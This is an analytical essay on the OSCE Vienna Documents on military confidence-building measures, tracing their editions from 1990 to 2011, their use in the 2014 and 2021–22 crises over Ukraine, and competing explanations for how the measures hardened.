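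States also agreed to link their capitals through a computer network, with a contact point in each that could receive messages at any hour. Embassies alone would have struggled to handle requests with a 48-hour deadline.

The 1990 text tightened one rule on exercises by lowering the threshold from 75,000 troops to 40,000. A state could not hold an exercise above that size unless it had announced it by 15 November two calendar years earlier. Like the Stockholm measures, all these rules were "politically binding", so the states had made them more precise and easier to check without raising their formal status.

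### 1992 and 1994: smaller exercises and fewer large ones

The states adopted the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1992* (1992) on 4 March 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The 1990 edition listed 34 states and the new one 48, most of the newcomers being former Soviet republics. According to von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, the main purpose of the update was to include the new members. But it also brought the last reduction in the thresholds, so it was more important than that purpose suggests.

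States now had to give notice of activities involving at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, down from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They had to invite observers to activities involving at least 13,000 troops, down from 17,000, or at least 300 tanks. Previously, observation had no tank threshold. For amphibious landings and parachute assaults, the observer threshold fell from 5,000 troops to 3,500.

The 1992 edition also covered mobilisation. A state preparing for a long war may fill its skeleton units with reservists before it moves anything towards a border. States now had to give 42 days' notice before activating such a unit with more than 2,000 troops for more than 21 days. They also had to report large temporary troop increases in active units. If the troops had no warning, as in an alert, the state had to report by the time the increase took effect.

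Other additions helped visitors identify the equipment they saw. States exchanged technical data and photographs of each type of major weapon, including interior views of vehicles that looked like armoured personnel carriers but served another purpose. The first state to deploy a new type of weapon in the zone had to demonstrate it to the others.

The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1994* (1994), adopted that November, kept the troop thresholds but also required notice and observers for any activity with at least 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, even if troop numbers were below the thresholds. States had also closed much of the gap in evaluation visits by opening reserve units to visitors when those units were activated.

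By 1994 a government no longer had to give reasons when it asked for an inspection, which made a request less of an accusation and inspections easier to treat as routine. The inspecting state could also invite other countries to provide members of its four-person team.

The 1994 text set the strictest limits on exercises in the series up to that point. A state could hold only one activity with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any two calendar years. Each year it could hold up to six smaller activities with more than 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and only three of these could exceed 25,000 troops or 400 tanks. It could not hold more than three activities above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks at once.

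The Vienna Documents still set no ceiling on the size of a single exercise. A government could assemble 100,000 troops if it announced the plan in time and held no other activity above 40,000 troops in the same two years. The limit on simultaneous activities partly closed the loophole for exercises held side by side, but it did not cover those with fewer than 13,000 troops and fewer than 300 tanks.

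States also began to exchange information on defence planning. They described their military doctrine, the future size of their forces and, where available, their spending estimates for the next five years. This information also covered forces outside the zone, such as American and Canadian forces at home and Russian forces in Siberia.

The 1994 edition also added voluntary measures. States promised joint training and exchanges between their armed forces "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", much the same wording that had weakened the measures of 1975. They also "encouraged" one another to give neighbours information about small exercises near their borders. But a state that had failed to send its yearly data now had to explain why at the annual meeting and give a date by which it would comply.

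### The documents compared

| Document | Notice required from | Notice period | Observers required from | Inspections each state must accept | Limits on large exercises | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | No requirement | None | None | Europe, but only 250 km inside the frontier for the Soviet Union and Turkey |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | 17,000 troops | 3 a year | Above 40,000 troops, only if in the calendar by the previous November; above 75,000, only if announced a year earlier still | Whole of Europe, to the Urals |
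| Vienna, 1990 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | 17,000 troops | 3 a year, plus up to 15 evaluation visits | Above 40,000 troops, only if announced by November of the year before last and listed in the calendar | Same |
| Vienna, 1992 and 1994 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks; from 1994 also 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; from 1994 also 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 3 a year, plus up to 15 evaluation visits | By 1994, one activity above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in two years, and six a year between that size and 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Madrid mandate's definition |
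| Vienna, 1999 and 2011 | Unchanged | 42 days | Unchanged | 3 a year, plus evaluation visits | Caps of the same kind | Madrid mandate's definition |

The table leaves out the separate thresholds for landings and parachute assaults, and the exception for alerts.

The rules for an exercise of 14,000 troops, organised as a division with fewer than 250 tanks, tightened in stages. In 1975 it was well below the notification threshold, so the host could choose whether to announce it. Under the Stockholm Document, the host had to give 42 days' notice but did not have to invite observers, because the exercise had fewer than 17,000 troops. The 1990 Vienna Document changed neither requirement. From 1992 the host had to give notice and invite observers, and every other participating state could send two. By 1994 the exercise also counted towards the six that a state could hold in a year.

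According to von Arx, a Soviet-type motor rifle division had 14,300 troops. This was above the notification threshold that applied from 1986, so a state had to announce any exercise with a full division.

### Two treaties beside a political text

Two days after the states adopted the first Vienna Document, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, in Paris. The Vienna Document required states to report their tanks but didn't limit how many they could keep. The CFE Treaty limited its parties to a combined total of 40,000 battle tanks, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles and 40,000 artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Urals, and required them to destroy or otherwise remove the surplus. Its stated aims included ending the ability to launch a surprise attack.

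The *CFE Treaty* (1990) set ceilings on weapons such as tanks, so it needed stricter definitions than the Vienna Document's yearly list. Otherwise, a state could evade a ceiling by calling its tanks something else. The treaty defines a battle tank by its gun, protection and mobility, and sets a minimum weight of 16.5 tonnes for tracked models. The parties also exchanged data every year and had to accept more intrusive inspections than those under the Vienna Document.

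The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in March 1992, revived the American proposal of 1955. Its parties could fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's entire territory, including Siberia and North America, and share the pictures. This gave countries without satellites a way to look for forces they had not been told about. The country being observed could still insist on supplying the aircraft.

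The CFE Treaty limited how many heavy weapons the former opponents could have, Open Skies let governments observe territory from the air, and the Vienna Document gave them information about what armies were doing and when. Only the Vienna Document applied to every CSCE state. In 2011 it covered 56 states, while the CFE Treaty had 30 parties. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, for instance, took part in the Vienna Document but not in the CFE Treaty.

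None of these texts explains why the states did not make the Vienna Document a treaty as well. The simplest explanation is that the talks continued under a mandate for "politically binding" measures. But the political form also let the measures take effect sooner. The 1990 edition took effect on 1 January 1991, about six weeks after its adoption. The CFE Treaty, signed the same week, entered into force in November 1992. Open Skies did not enter into force until January 2002, by which time the states had issued four editions of the Vienna Document. When the Soviet Union broke up, the new states could also join the next edition without ratification by dozens of parliaments.

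The Vienna Documents also had less need to be legally binding. A government that scraps thousands of tanks cannot rebuild its army quickly, so it will want the firmest available guarantee that its neighbours are doing the same. If another state fails to reciprocate, a government that has only sent out a list of its brigades loses much less, and it can stop sending the list the following year.

### 1999: new chapters, old thresholds

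The states adopted the next edition at their Istanbul summit in November 1999. According to von Arx, who co-ordinated work on the later revision for the OSCE, the 1999 edition introduced chapters on regional measures and defence planning. The 1994 edition had already included the exchange on defence planning and encouraged neighbours to make their own arrangements for exercises below the thresholds. The regional chapter gave such arrangements more prominence, but left it to the states concerned to agree on them.

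The troop thresholds did not change between 1992 and 2011, while armies shrank and reorganised. By 2011 many European forces trained and operated in brigades or task forces of 3,000 to 5,000 troops. An exercise by such a unit could be militarily important and still fall far below the 9,000-troop threshold. Because the thresholds had been suited to the divisions of the early 1990s, the measures had become less useful for giving warning, even though nobody had weakened them.

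Governments knew about the problem but did little about it. Between 2000 and 2009 they took only five decisions on the Vienna Document, all about applying existing rules, including the format of notices and the electronic distribution of data. On six other matters they could not reach consensus, and the chair of the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, the body responsible for the Vienna Document, instead issued statements that did not have the status of decisions. In one of these, in 2005, the chair proposed that a state with no exercise large enough to require notice in a given year voluntarily announce its largest one.

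### Why the 2011 edition changed so little

The dispute over the CFE Treaty made agreement on the Vienna Document harder. In 1999 the treaty's parties had signed an adapted version that no longer divided Europe into two blocs, but only a few ratified it. Western governments held that Russia first had to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova, while Russia denied that ratification was connected to withdrawal. In December 2007 Russia suspended its implementation of the original treaty. Some governments then refused to negotiate on the Vienna Document, and Russia put forward proposals for it that drew on the adapted treaty.

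The CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document had been useful partly because they were separate, but diplomats now treated them as parts of one bargain. Russia had stopped participating in the CFE Treaty even though it was legally binding. The quarrel also affected the Vienna Document, which was only politically binding.

A procedural decision in May 2010 allowed the Forum to amend individual provisions at any time. Each amendment would normally take effect on the day of its adoption and replace the old provision. The states also committed to reissuing the whole document at least every five years, starting no later than 2011. In October they agreed to take national holidays into account when planning inspections and visits. Von Arx credits this seemingly trivial Russian proposal with breaking the deadlock. At their summit in Astana that December, the heads of state and government called for a modernised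 document.

The most important proposal would have lowered the notification thresholds. It had 35 co-sponsors among the 56 states, more than any earlier proposal in the Forum, but adoption required consensus. It would apparently have required many more notices from Russia but almost no extra ones from Western countries.

Russia wanted states to exchange information on naval forces and to announce large military transits and the activities of multinational rapid reaction forces. These rules would probably have affected NATO more than Russia. Each side was thus asking for openness about the forces that worried it most, and neither had much reason to accept the other's proposals without a larger bargain.

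In the spring of 2011, Moscow announced that it no longer supported an immediate substantial update. It was willing to agree on technical points that year but wanted to leave the rest until the future of the CFE Treaty was clearer. Russian officials said that they did not want new commitments during a large reform of their armed forces, that they had lost much of their expertise in arms control, and that the prospects for conventional arms control were uncertain. Defence ministries in several other countries were also cautious or unwilling, despite what their leaders had said in Astana. At least one state even blocked a decision to allow digital cameras, which most inspectors had been using for years.

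The Forum adopted the new edition in November 2011, and it took effect on 1 December. According to the OSCE article *Vienna Document 2011*, the new edition incorporated nine decisions from the previous two years. Besides the rule on holidays, these added suggested topics for commanders' briefings, a standard accuracy for map co-ordinates, and permission for states to demonstrate new weapons before formally deploying them. The article calls the new edition "more than a technical update", but that description fits only the promise to reissue the document regularly. About eighteen proposals were still pending, including those for lower thresholds and larger inspection quotas. The new procedure obliged governments to publish another edition within five years, but they still needed consensus to change any threshold or quota.

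## Did the measures hold when states prepared for war?

Before 2014, governments rarely used the 48-hour procedure for asking about unusual military activity. In a statement to the OSCE, the Delegation of Belarus (2022) counts several uses in 1991, one in 1999 and three in 2008, the year Russia and Georgia went to war. Belarus itself used the procedure in 1999 to ask a number of states about NATO's military action against Yugoslavia, and it says they ignored some of its requests. If so, other states had left such requests unanswered before Russia did.

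### Ukraine, 2014

In early March 2014, as Russia was taking control of Crimea, Ukraine invited other OSCE states to send military representatives under a clause on voluntary visits that no state had used before. Shakirov's *The Future of the Vienna Document* (2019), a report for the Moscow-based PIR Center, says the visitors tried several times to enter the peninsula, but unidentified armed men stopped them. Russia at first denied that such men were its soldiers, and President Vladimir Putin acknowledged a Russian role only in April.

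The inspection rules depend on the host government controlling the territory it opens to observers. No clause covered the situation in Crimea, where Ukraine wanted observers but could not get them in, and Russia did not admit to being in control.

Elsewhere the measures worked more or less as written. By the end of October, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits in Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in five visits in Russia. Under the quotas of the 1990s, no state had to accept more than 18 inspections and evaluation visits a year, so Ukraine probably accepted some of its visits voluntarily. Governments also questioned both countries under the consultation procedure.

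Russia continued to admit foreign officers to its territory during the conflict. However, the inspectors could not track a build-up along a long border with five visits in ten months, and they had no access to the place where Russian forces had already acted.

### Staying below the numbers

Governments could also keep large exercises out of view without refusing anything. *Back to the Future* (Schaller 2018) describes four ways to do this. A government can split an exercise into parts that each fall below the thresholds, or call it as a snap drill, without warning the troops. It can also use forces that the rules do not cover, such as paramilitary units or naval land forces, or hold the exercise on the edge of the zone.

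The first two methods, which Russia did not invent, relied on gaps that NATO governments had helped to leave open: the exception for alerts and the separate counting of exercises not "under a single operational command".

Zapad-2017, one of a series of large Russian exercises named "West", is the usual example. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number at which they had to invite observers from every participating state. Western officials suspected the real number was several times higher. If the drills held elsewhere in Russia at the same time had their own commands, the declared figure could have been accurate while leaving out most of the troops.

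Shakirov, who otherwise wants the rules to take more account of Russian interests, advised Moscow to be more open about its unannounced readiness checks and to allow full observation of major exercises. Neither step would have required new rules. Russia had itself proposed the decision adopted in 2012 on giving notice of major exercises below the thresholds.

Inspections continued in these years. In April 2018, for example, a joint Russian and Belarusian team inspected an area in the United Kingdom. But inspectors could only check whether what they saw followed the rules, and the rules allowed two exercises of 8,000 troops each to take place next to each other.

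### Why there was no edition after 2011

Under the procedure agreed in 2010, the next edition of the Vienna Document was due by 2016. The states adopted four small amendments in 2012 and 2013, then stopped when relations collapsed over Ukraine.

Western governments had by then become the main advocates of a new edition. Proposals from around 2016 would have lowered the notification thresholds, allowed more or larger inspections, strengthened the consultation procedure and created independent fact-finding missions. Schaller suggested closing the loophole for split exercises by removing the condition about a single command. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), Germany and 33 co-sponsors submitted the latest package in 2019, but Russia "categorically rejected" it. The sponsors included every NATO member as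 well as Sweden, Finland, Georgia and Ukraine.

Moscow's main reason, in Shakirov's account, was that it would not treat the Vienna Document separately from the rest of European security. It wanted normal military relations with NATO and talks on conventional arms control as part of the same settlement. NATO governments wanted to update only the document, mainly to make Russian military activity more transparent, and they officially described Russia's actions as a fundamental challenge to the alliance. Russian officials could reasonably ask what they would gain. Shakirov writes that Russia could have raised other subjects in return, including NATO's rotating forces in its eastern member states, navies, and the American missile defence bases in Europe.

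The Western package would probably have required more of Russia than of the states that sponsored it, as the earlier proposal to lower the thresholds apparently did. But Moscow's condition, like the Soviet demand at Belgrade that détente progress first, would have allowed new rules only when governments needed them least.

The German Foreign Office blames Russia alone for the missed updates since 2016. That is fair for those years, but Schaller and Shakirov, who look at the dispute from different sides, both point out that Western governments showed little interest in updates in the 2000s, when an agreement would have been easier.

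### The winter of 2021–22

Ukraine had already tried the consultation procedure in April 2021, during an earlier Russian build-up, but Russia stayed away from the meeting Ukraine requested. The OSCE's two decision-making bodies, the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation, met jointly on 14 April. EU states drew up recommendations there that Russia never followed, according to *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*, a report by Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform.

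Russia was still using its own rights under the Vienna Document in late 2021, when its officers inspected Latvian forces. But when Latvia planned to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, near Ukraine and Belarus, on 24–29 January 2022, Russia refused, citing the Covid-19 pandemic. Latvia's defence ministry replied that the pandemic had not stopped Russia from holding exercises. SWP (2025), a research institute in Berlin, writes that Russia suspended mutual inspections altogether about a month before the invasion.

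That left the consultation procedure. The Baltic states used it to question Belarus, where Russian troops were arriving for an exercise called Union Resolve 2022, and Ukraine used it to question Russia.

| Date in 2022 | Questions to Belarus | Questions to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Lithuania asks about the exercise, also for Latvia and Estonia | |
| 11 February | | Ukraine asks about the build-up near its border and in Crimea |
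| 12 February | Belarus replies | |
| 13 February | | Ukraine requests a meeting |
| 14 February | First meeting; Belarus attends, Russia does not | Russia replies that it has nothing to explain |
| 15 February | | First meeting; Russia does not attend |
| 16 February | Joint meeting of both OSCE bodies; Belarus attends, Russia does not | |
| 24 February | Russia invades Ukraine, partly from Belarus | |

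Belarus took part in the procedure but disclosed little. Its delegation said that the exercise was below the notification thresholds and that Belarus was not obliged to explain it. The delegation added that Belarus had voluntarily made two statements at the Forum, briefed military attachés, accredited more than 150 media representatives and invited Lithuania and Latvia to send observers.

The Baltic delegates did not believe the claim about the thresholds. Their statements are attached to the record of the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022). Lithuania quoted a Belarusian general who had said on 21 January that almost all the Belarusian armed forces would take part, together with Russian airborne troops and units from Russia's Eastern Military District. That was hard to reconcile with a total below 9,000 troops. Lithuania asked how many troops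 and major weapons were involved, when the Russians would go home, and whether Belarus would let other states visit the area, but it got no satisfactory answer to any of these questions.

The new information in Belarus's reply, according to Lithuania, was that some of the units from the Eastern Military District were carrying out tasks outside the exercise. Those units are normally based in the far east of Russia, and by Belarus's own account the exercise did not fully explain their presence near Ukraine. Eight days before the invasion began, Lithuania asked what the tasks were.

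Ukraine's questions to Russia were just as specific. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE* reports that Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba asked for the purpose, precise location and end date of the activities, and for the formations and equipment involved. Two days later he said that Russia had failed to respond, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. The Russian Foreign Ministry claimed to have replied that Russia was conducting no "unusual" activities near Ukraine. Kuleba may not have counted a bare denial as a response.

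On 14 February Russia formally repeated that none of its activity was significant enough to require information under the document. It said it would not attend the consultations or any joint meeting, and that it opposed any decision there. It also accused Ukraine of massing forces and shelling civilians in Donbas. The next day its arms control delegation in Vienna described the activity as "routine and scheduled military exercises", according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. By then the United States was reporting an invasion force, and Kyiv Post reported more than 140,000 Russian soldiers.

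Both governments had largely answered a different question from the one they were asked. The consultation procedure, unlike the rules on advance notice, has no troop threshold. Even if every Russian exercise had involved fewer than 9,000 troops, Ukraine would still have been entitled to ask why so many were taking place on its border at once.

Ukraine then called a joint session of the two OSCE bodies. The UK government's *Special OSCE meeting on the situation in and around Ukraine* records Britain's complaint that Russia had boycotted every meeting Ukraine called under this procedure. The other states could deplore Russia's absence and recommend that it withdraw its forces, but they could not order it to.

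### Failure or warning?

Some observers had given up on the measures as a crisis tool well before 2022. Shakirov quotes the researcher Johan Engvall, who concluded from Georgia and Crimea that the Vienna Document was "too weak a tool in a severe crisis situation". Events in the winter of 2021–22 support his conclusion. Russia shut out inspectors when they would have been most useful, and it disclosed no troop numbers. It faced no immediate consequences within the OSCE, where it could block any decision.

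But Robert Barry, the American negotiator at Stockholm, had conceded in 1986 that such measures cannot stop a government set on war. A breach can still serve as a warning. Latvia's delegate argued along these lines on 16 February, saying that unless Belarus gave concrete answers, the other states had every reason to conclude that it and Russia had "something to hide".

This was correct, but it was weaker evidence at the time than it looks in hindsight. Russia had also boycotted the procedure in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring, so a government that remembered this could see the second boycott as a repeat of the first. The refusal of inspections was ambiguous too, because many governments had restricted travel during the pandemic.

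The United States was already publicly describing an invasion force on the day Ukraine sent its first request, so the procedure did not discover the troops. It produced a formal Russian denial that anything unusual was happening, which was circulated to all the participating states, and the Belarusian admission about units outside the exercise. These statements helped governments judge the intelligence they already had, particularly governments reluctant to rely on American claims, but would have been of little use without that intelligence.

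On balance, the measures gave warning, though it could be misread. They did not restrain Russia, and no CSCE text had given the other states the means to use them for that purpose. Governments then had to decide for themselves whether to arm Ukraine, threaten sanctions or evacuate their embassies, and they did not need an OSCE finding to do so.

### Who still takes part

The German Foreign Office wrote in December 2025 that the Vienna Document was "an applicable and politically binding agreement for all 57 OSCE participating States". It added that Russia had permanently stopped implementing it in March 2022, and that Armenia and Azerbaijan, which have fought each other, were implementing it only to a limited extent.

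Other states have also reduced their participation. SWP reports that Ukraine declared after the invasion that it would no longer meet its reporting obligations, which is understandable because its lists of units would have gone to the army attacking it. Others then stopped sending information to Russia and Belarus over the OSCE's communications network. According to Graef (2025), EU and NATO members and like-minded states follow a policy of "no business as usual" that rules out military inspections in both countries.

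Russia cites Western restrictions to justify its own conduct. In *Russia's military transparency and NATO countries' provocative military activities*, a statement to the OSCE, Bushuev (2025) said that Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands openly refused to invite Russia to visits and military contacts, and that Czechia, Poland and Ukraine marked some of their data as not for all participating states. He said Russia had therefore been "obliged to take relevant countermeasures", including on the Vienna Document. His order of events is misleading, since Russia suspended inspections before the invasion and before the restrictions he listed. But he did not claim that Russia had left the Vienna Document or that the document no longer applied.

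Both sides are in effect using the remedy that Barry described in 1986, which is to suspend their own obligations in response to a violation. No court or agency can decide which side was entitled to do so first.

The reminders continue all the same. In June 2025 a Russian delegate complained, in a statement the OSCE circulated, that his delegation had received three requests in a month from Estonia, then chairing the Forum, to explain why it had not submitted military data for 2024.

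The German Foreign Office reports many inspections, visits and other measures among the remaining states, some of them bilateral, and Germany's armed forces still run a centre that organises them. These contacts keep trained inspectors in practice, but most are now between governments that do not expect to attack one another. The Vienna Document is still formally "binding for all 57" states, because they have never agreed to end it and Russia cannot repeal it alone, but in practice it does not bind Russia, whose forces worry the others most.

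### Zapad-2025

Belarus is a more complicated case. It still sends notices and invites observers, and it did both for Zapad-2025, a military exercise it held with Russia from 12 to 16 September 2025.

Belarus's first notice of Zapad 2025 listed more than 13,000 troops, enough to make observation mandatory, according to Interfax's *Minsk informs Western states about upcoming Belarusian-Russian exercise Zapad 2025*. In May 2025 Belarus announced that it would almost halve the exercise and move it away from its western border. BelTA, the Belarusian state news agency, quoted a defence official in *Belarus' Defense Ministry to invite foreign observers to Zapad 2025* (2025) as saying that the rules no longer required observers but that Belarus would invite some anyway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Downsizes Zapad 2025 to Reduce Escalation Risks* (2025) noted that the smaller exercise might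 not even require notice.

Belarus still gave notice of the Zapad 2025 exercise. According to BelTA's *Set of measures taken by Belarus to make Zapad 2025 army exercise* (2025), it sent the details 42 days ahead, declared 6,850 troops and invited all 56 other OSCE states. Representatives of 23 countries came, including the United States, Hungary and Turkey, as did an official from the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre. Most NATO and EU members stayed away.

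Before the exercise, *A moderate demonstration of power* (2025), by the Warsaw research centre OSW, cited a fairly similar Lithuanian intelligence estimate for Belarus of 8,000 troops, 2,000 of them Russian. That was still below the notification threshold of 9,000. Lithuania's security service, VSD, concluded afterwards that activity near Lithuania had been much smaller than in earlier Zapad exercises, although Belarusian forces had been active in border areas after all.

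The openness did not extend to the Russian part of the exercise. The Lithuanian estimate for the whole exercise was 30,000 troops, which leaves about 22,000 outside Belarus. Bushuev praised both countries' transparency, but every notice, invitation and briefing he described was Belarusian. When an EU spokesperson asked both governments to comply fully with the Vienna Document, Bushuev answered with the remark about countermeasures. Russia may have owed other states notice and an invitation to observe, depending on where those 22,000 troops trained and how they were commanded.

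Bushuev complained that Poland had reported around 8,000 personnel to the OSCE for its exercise Iron Defender 2025, although a Polish deputy defence minister had said that about 30,000 took part. He also objected that NATO was holding several exercises at once under one operational concept. Poland's two figures may count different things, and Bushuev was not a neutral critic. But Western governments had made the same kinds of complaint about Zapad-2017, and the single-command rule allows both sides to leave related exercises out of a declared total.

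NATO members that ignored the Belarusian invitation gave up a chance to check the declared figure. They had some reason to be wary, since Belarus had also offered voluntary briefings and visits in February 2022 while refusing to say how many Russian troops it was hosting. In any case, they would have learned nothing about the troops in Russia from an escorted visit to a Belarusian training ground.

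### The two treaties

The legally binding agreements have fared worse. The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies in November 2020 and Russia followed in December 2021, so the treaty no longer provides for flights over either country. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and withdrew from it in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it too. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026) describes both treaties as having effectively ended.

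The Vienna Document's status as a political agreement did not protect it. Russia has abandoned all three agreements in practice. It left the treaties through their withdrawal procedures, but it could stop complying with the Vienna Document without formally leaving.

The Forum for Security Co-operation still meets. At the OSCE's *1140th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2026), on 24 June 2026 with Georgia in the chair, the first subject was Russia's war against Ukraine. That same month the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed modernising instruments such as the Vienna Document. States would develop a shared, continuously updated picture of military activity instead of exchanging data that is soon out of date, as they do now, and would pay more attention to destabilising behaviour than to troop numbers.

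Any new edition would still need Russia's consent. In September 2026 experts told a German parliamentary committee that the OSCE's existing instruments were lying idle and needed to be updated and used, according to the Bundestag's *Experten befürworten eine Stärkung der OSZE als Dialogforum* (2026) ("Experts favour strengthening the OSCE as a forum for dialogue"). Graef called for limited military contacts with Moscow before any wider political normalisation. Wolfgang Zellner, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, advised participating states to start planning immediately, without waiting for consensus.

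## Which conditions best explain the hardening?

The CSCE's military measures hardened in four steps between 1975 and 1994. Diplomats, historians and political scientists have explained these steps in at least eight ways. If a condition was missing at one step, the hardening as a whole did not depend on it, although another step may have depended on it.

| Condition | 1975: voluntary notice | 1983: Madrid mandate | 1986: inspections | 1990–94: barracks visits, lower thresholds |
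|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good East–West relations | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Reforming leadership in Moscow | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up meetings or a closing date | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier practice to learn from | None | Eight years | Eleven years | Also inspections since 1987 |
| Low cost to the armed forces | Yes | Yes, as no measure was fixed | Not for Soviet forces | Moderate |
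| Inspectors already at work | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trade with another subject | Frontiers and human rights | Human rights | Little | Parallel treaty on weapons |
| Neutral brokers | Active | Central | Less important | Little sign of them |
| Fear of accidental war | Yes | Rising | Easing | Fading |

The entries on cost and brokers are judgements. The table leaves out satellites because both superpowers had them throughout, so they cannot explain why the rules changed when they did. Inspections cannot explain the 1986 step either, because they resulted from it, but their good record made it easier to agree on barracks visits in 1990.

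### Good relations and bad

One explanation is that the measures followed détente. Rittberger and Zürn (1989), in *Towards Regulated Anarchy in East-West Relations*, describe East-West co-operation since 1945 as a series of upswings and downturns. They argue that governments usually co-operated more in each upswing than in the one before, and that in each downturn governments damaged existing arrangements but did not dismantle all of them. Rittberger and Zürn also suggest that a sharp conflict makes it harder to create common rules but does not directly affect whether governments keep the rules they have.

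The CSCE measures fit this pattern fairly well. States began to announce manoeuvres during détente and continued, with some defects, through the Polish crisis. The exception is the Madrid mandate, which delegates settled in the summer of 1983 while relations were getting worse. Although the mandate only told diplomats what to negotiate, it still counts against the détente explanation because it committed Moscow to negotiate binding measures for its territory as far as the Urals. At Belgrade, when relations were better, Moscow had accepted no new proposals.

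The state of superpower relations in 1986 is hard to classify. Kosaka shows that relations recovered during 1984 and 1985 and then stalled. In March 1986 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, expressed disappointment at what had followed the Geneva summit. In mid-June Washington decided to revive the foreign ministers' meeting that Moscow had cancelled, and on 26 June, in the Politburo, Gorbachev backed inspections. Better relations may have contributed to his decision, but it came too soon after Washington's to establish that they did. Soviet officials also wanted an agreement in Stockholm partly to improve relations, so the influence ran in both directions.

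Good relations alone do not explain the hardening, because the measures did not harden fastest in the 1990s, when relations were best. George and Borawski (1993), in *The Negotiations on Confidence and Security-Building Measures*, expected the measures to become more important after the Soviet Union broke up, partly because the new states could apply the same principles to one another. Governments lowered the thresholds in 1992, but Lachowski and Rotfeld (2002), in *Success or Failure?*, call the changes after the Cold War quantitative rather than qualitative. Governments considered more than 100 proposals in the talks of 1997–99, with modest results. The measures could do little about a war inside a state, such as the one in Chechnya. Schaller adds that many arms control agencies lost much of their funding once officials stopped worrying about surprise attack.

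Both tension and good relations seem to have contributed to the hardening. The exercises around Poland led Western governments to demand verifiable measures, and better relations later made such measures easier to accept. By the late 1990s relations were good enough to allow stricter rules, but few governments felt they needed them.

### Fear of war by mistake

One of the six premises Lachowski and Rotfeld list for the whole process is that both sides wanted to avoid an unintended major war. Fear of such a war lasted throughout the Cold War, so it cannot explain the timing of the four steps unless it rose before them.

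Fear of war rose sharply in 1983, but too late to produce the mandate, whose text nearly all the delegations had agreed on by mid-July. In early November a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, put part of the Soviet military on high alert, although Kosaka notes that, according to much recent research, escalation to nuclear war was unlikely. On 14 November the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, wrote to Margaret Thatcher that the public sensed the worst East–West relations since the Cuban crisis of 1962. The alarm helps explain why foreign ministers came to the opening of the Stockholm conference in January 1984. Their delegates then took 32 months to agree on measures to reduce the risk of war.

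Soviet commanders also had reasons for secrecy that persisted despite a shared fear of accidents. Lundin retells a conversation between Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet negotiator, and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who headed the General Staff before Akhromeyev. Grinevsky argued that notification and exchanges of information would expose NATO's aggressive policies. Ogarkov unfolded a map of recent joint manoeuvres. Five arrows ran into West Germany, and shaded areas along the frontier marked where Soviet forces would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. Ogarkov explained that his forces trained to attack because they did not intend to wait to be attacked, as they had in 1941.

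An army with such plans had a great deal to hide from foreign observers. The Soviet military had little to lose from the measures of 1975, but it had much more to lose from the concession of 1986, so low stakes cannot explain that concession.

### New leaders and new policies

The change of leadership in Moscow best explains the inspections. The mandate had been in force for eighteen months under Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, and neither accepted inspections. Gorbachev accepted them against the advice of his most senior officer. Lundin counts the deaths of several old Soviet leaders in quick succession among the coincidences that helped the process.

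Moscow took the first two steps under Leonid Brezhnev and Andropov, so a reforming leader cannot explain them. In *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures (CSBM)*, Rittberger, Efinger and Mendler (1988) date an earlier change in Soviet policy to the late 1970s, when Moscow, previously indifferent, adopted its own programme. The programme was mostly declarations, but it gave Soviet diplomats a reason to want a conference.

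American policy changed too, before Gorbachev took office. The Reagan administration at first regarded these negotiations as "arms control junk food", a phrase Rittberger and colleagues take from the journalist Strobe Talbott. During 1984 it played down the link with human rights it had insisted on and began to look for at least a modest security agreement. Rittberger and colleagues give two reasons: voters were worried about the arms race in an election year, and allied governments had accepted new American missiles despite mass protests and needed something to show for it.

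Leadership therefore mattered on both sides. The United States had wanted inspections all along, so its leaders only had to take the conference seriously, while Soviet leaders had to reverse their country's position.

### Deadlines, small states and brokers

Rittberger and colleagues also credit the CSCE's procedures. The Stockholm conference had to finish before the next follow-up meeting opened in Vienna in November 1986, so delegates were under pressure to agree. The consensus rule gave smaller countries a real say in decisions. Many of them were more exposed to a surprise attack than the superpowers were, and they kept the measures on the agenda when Washington and Moscow showed little interest.

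The same procedures also failed at times. The Belgrade meeting ended without any new measures, and the states missed the 2016 deadline for a new Vienna Document. Lundin recalls that delegates in the mid-1980s said more than once that nobody could put them under time pressure. A deadline probably has little effect unless governments already want an agreement and are holding out for better terms.

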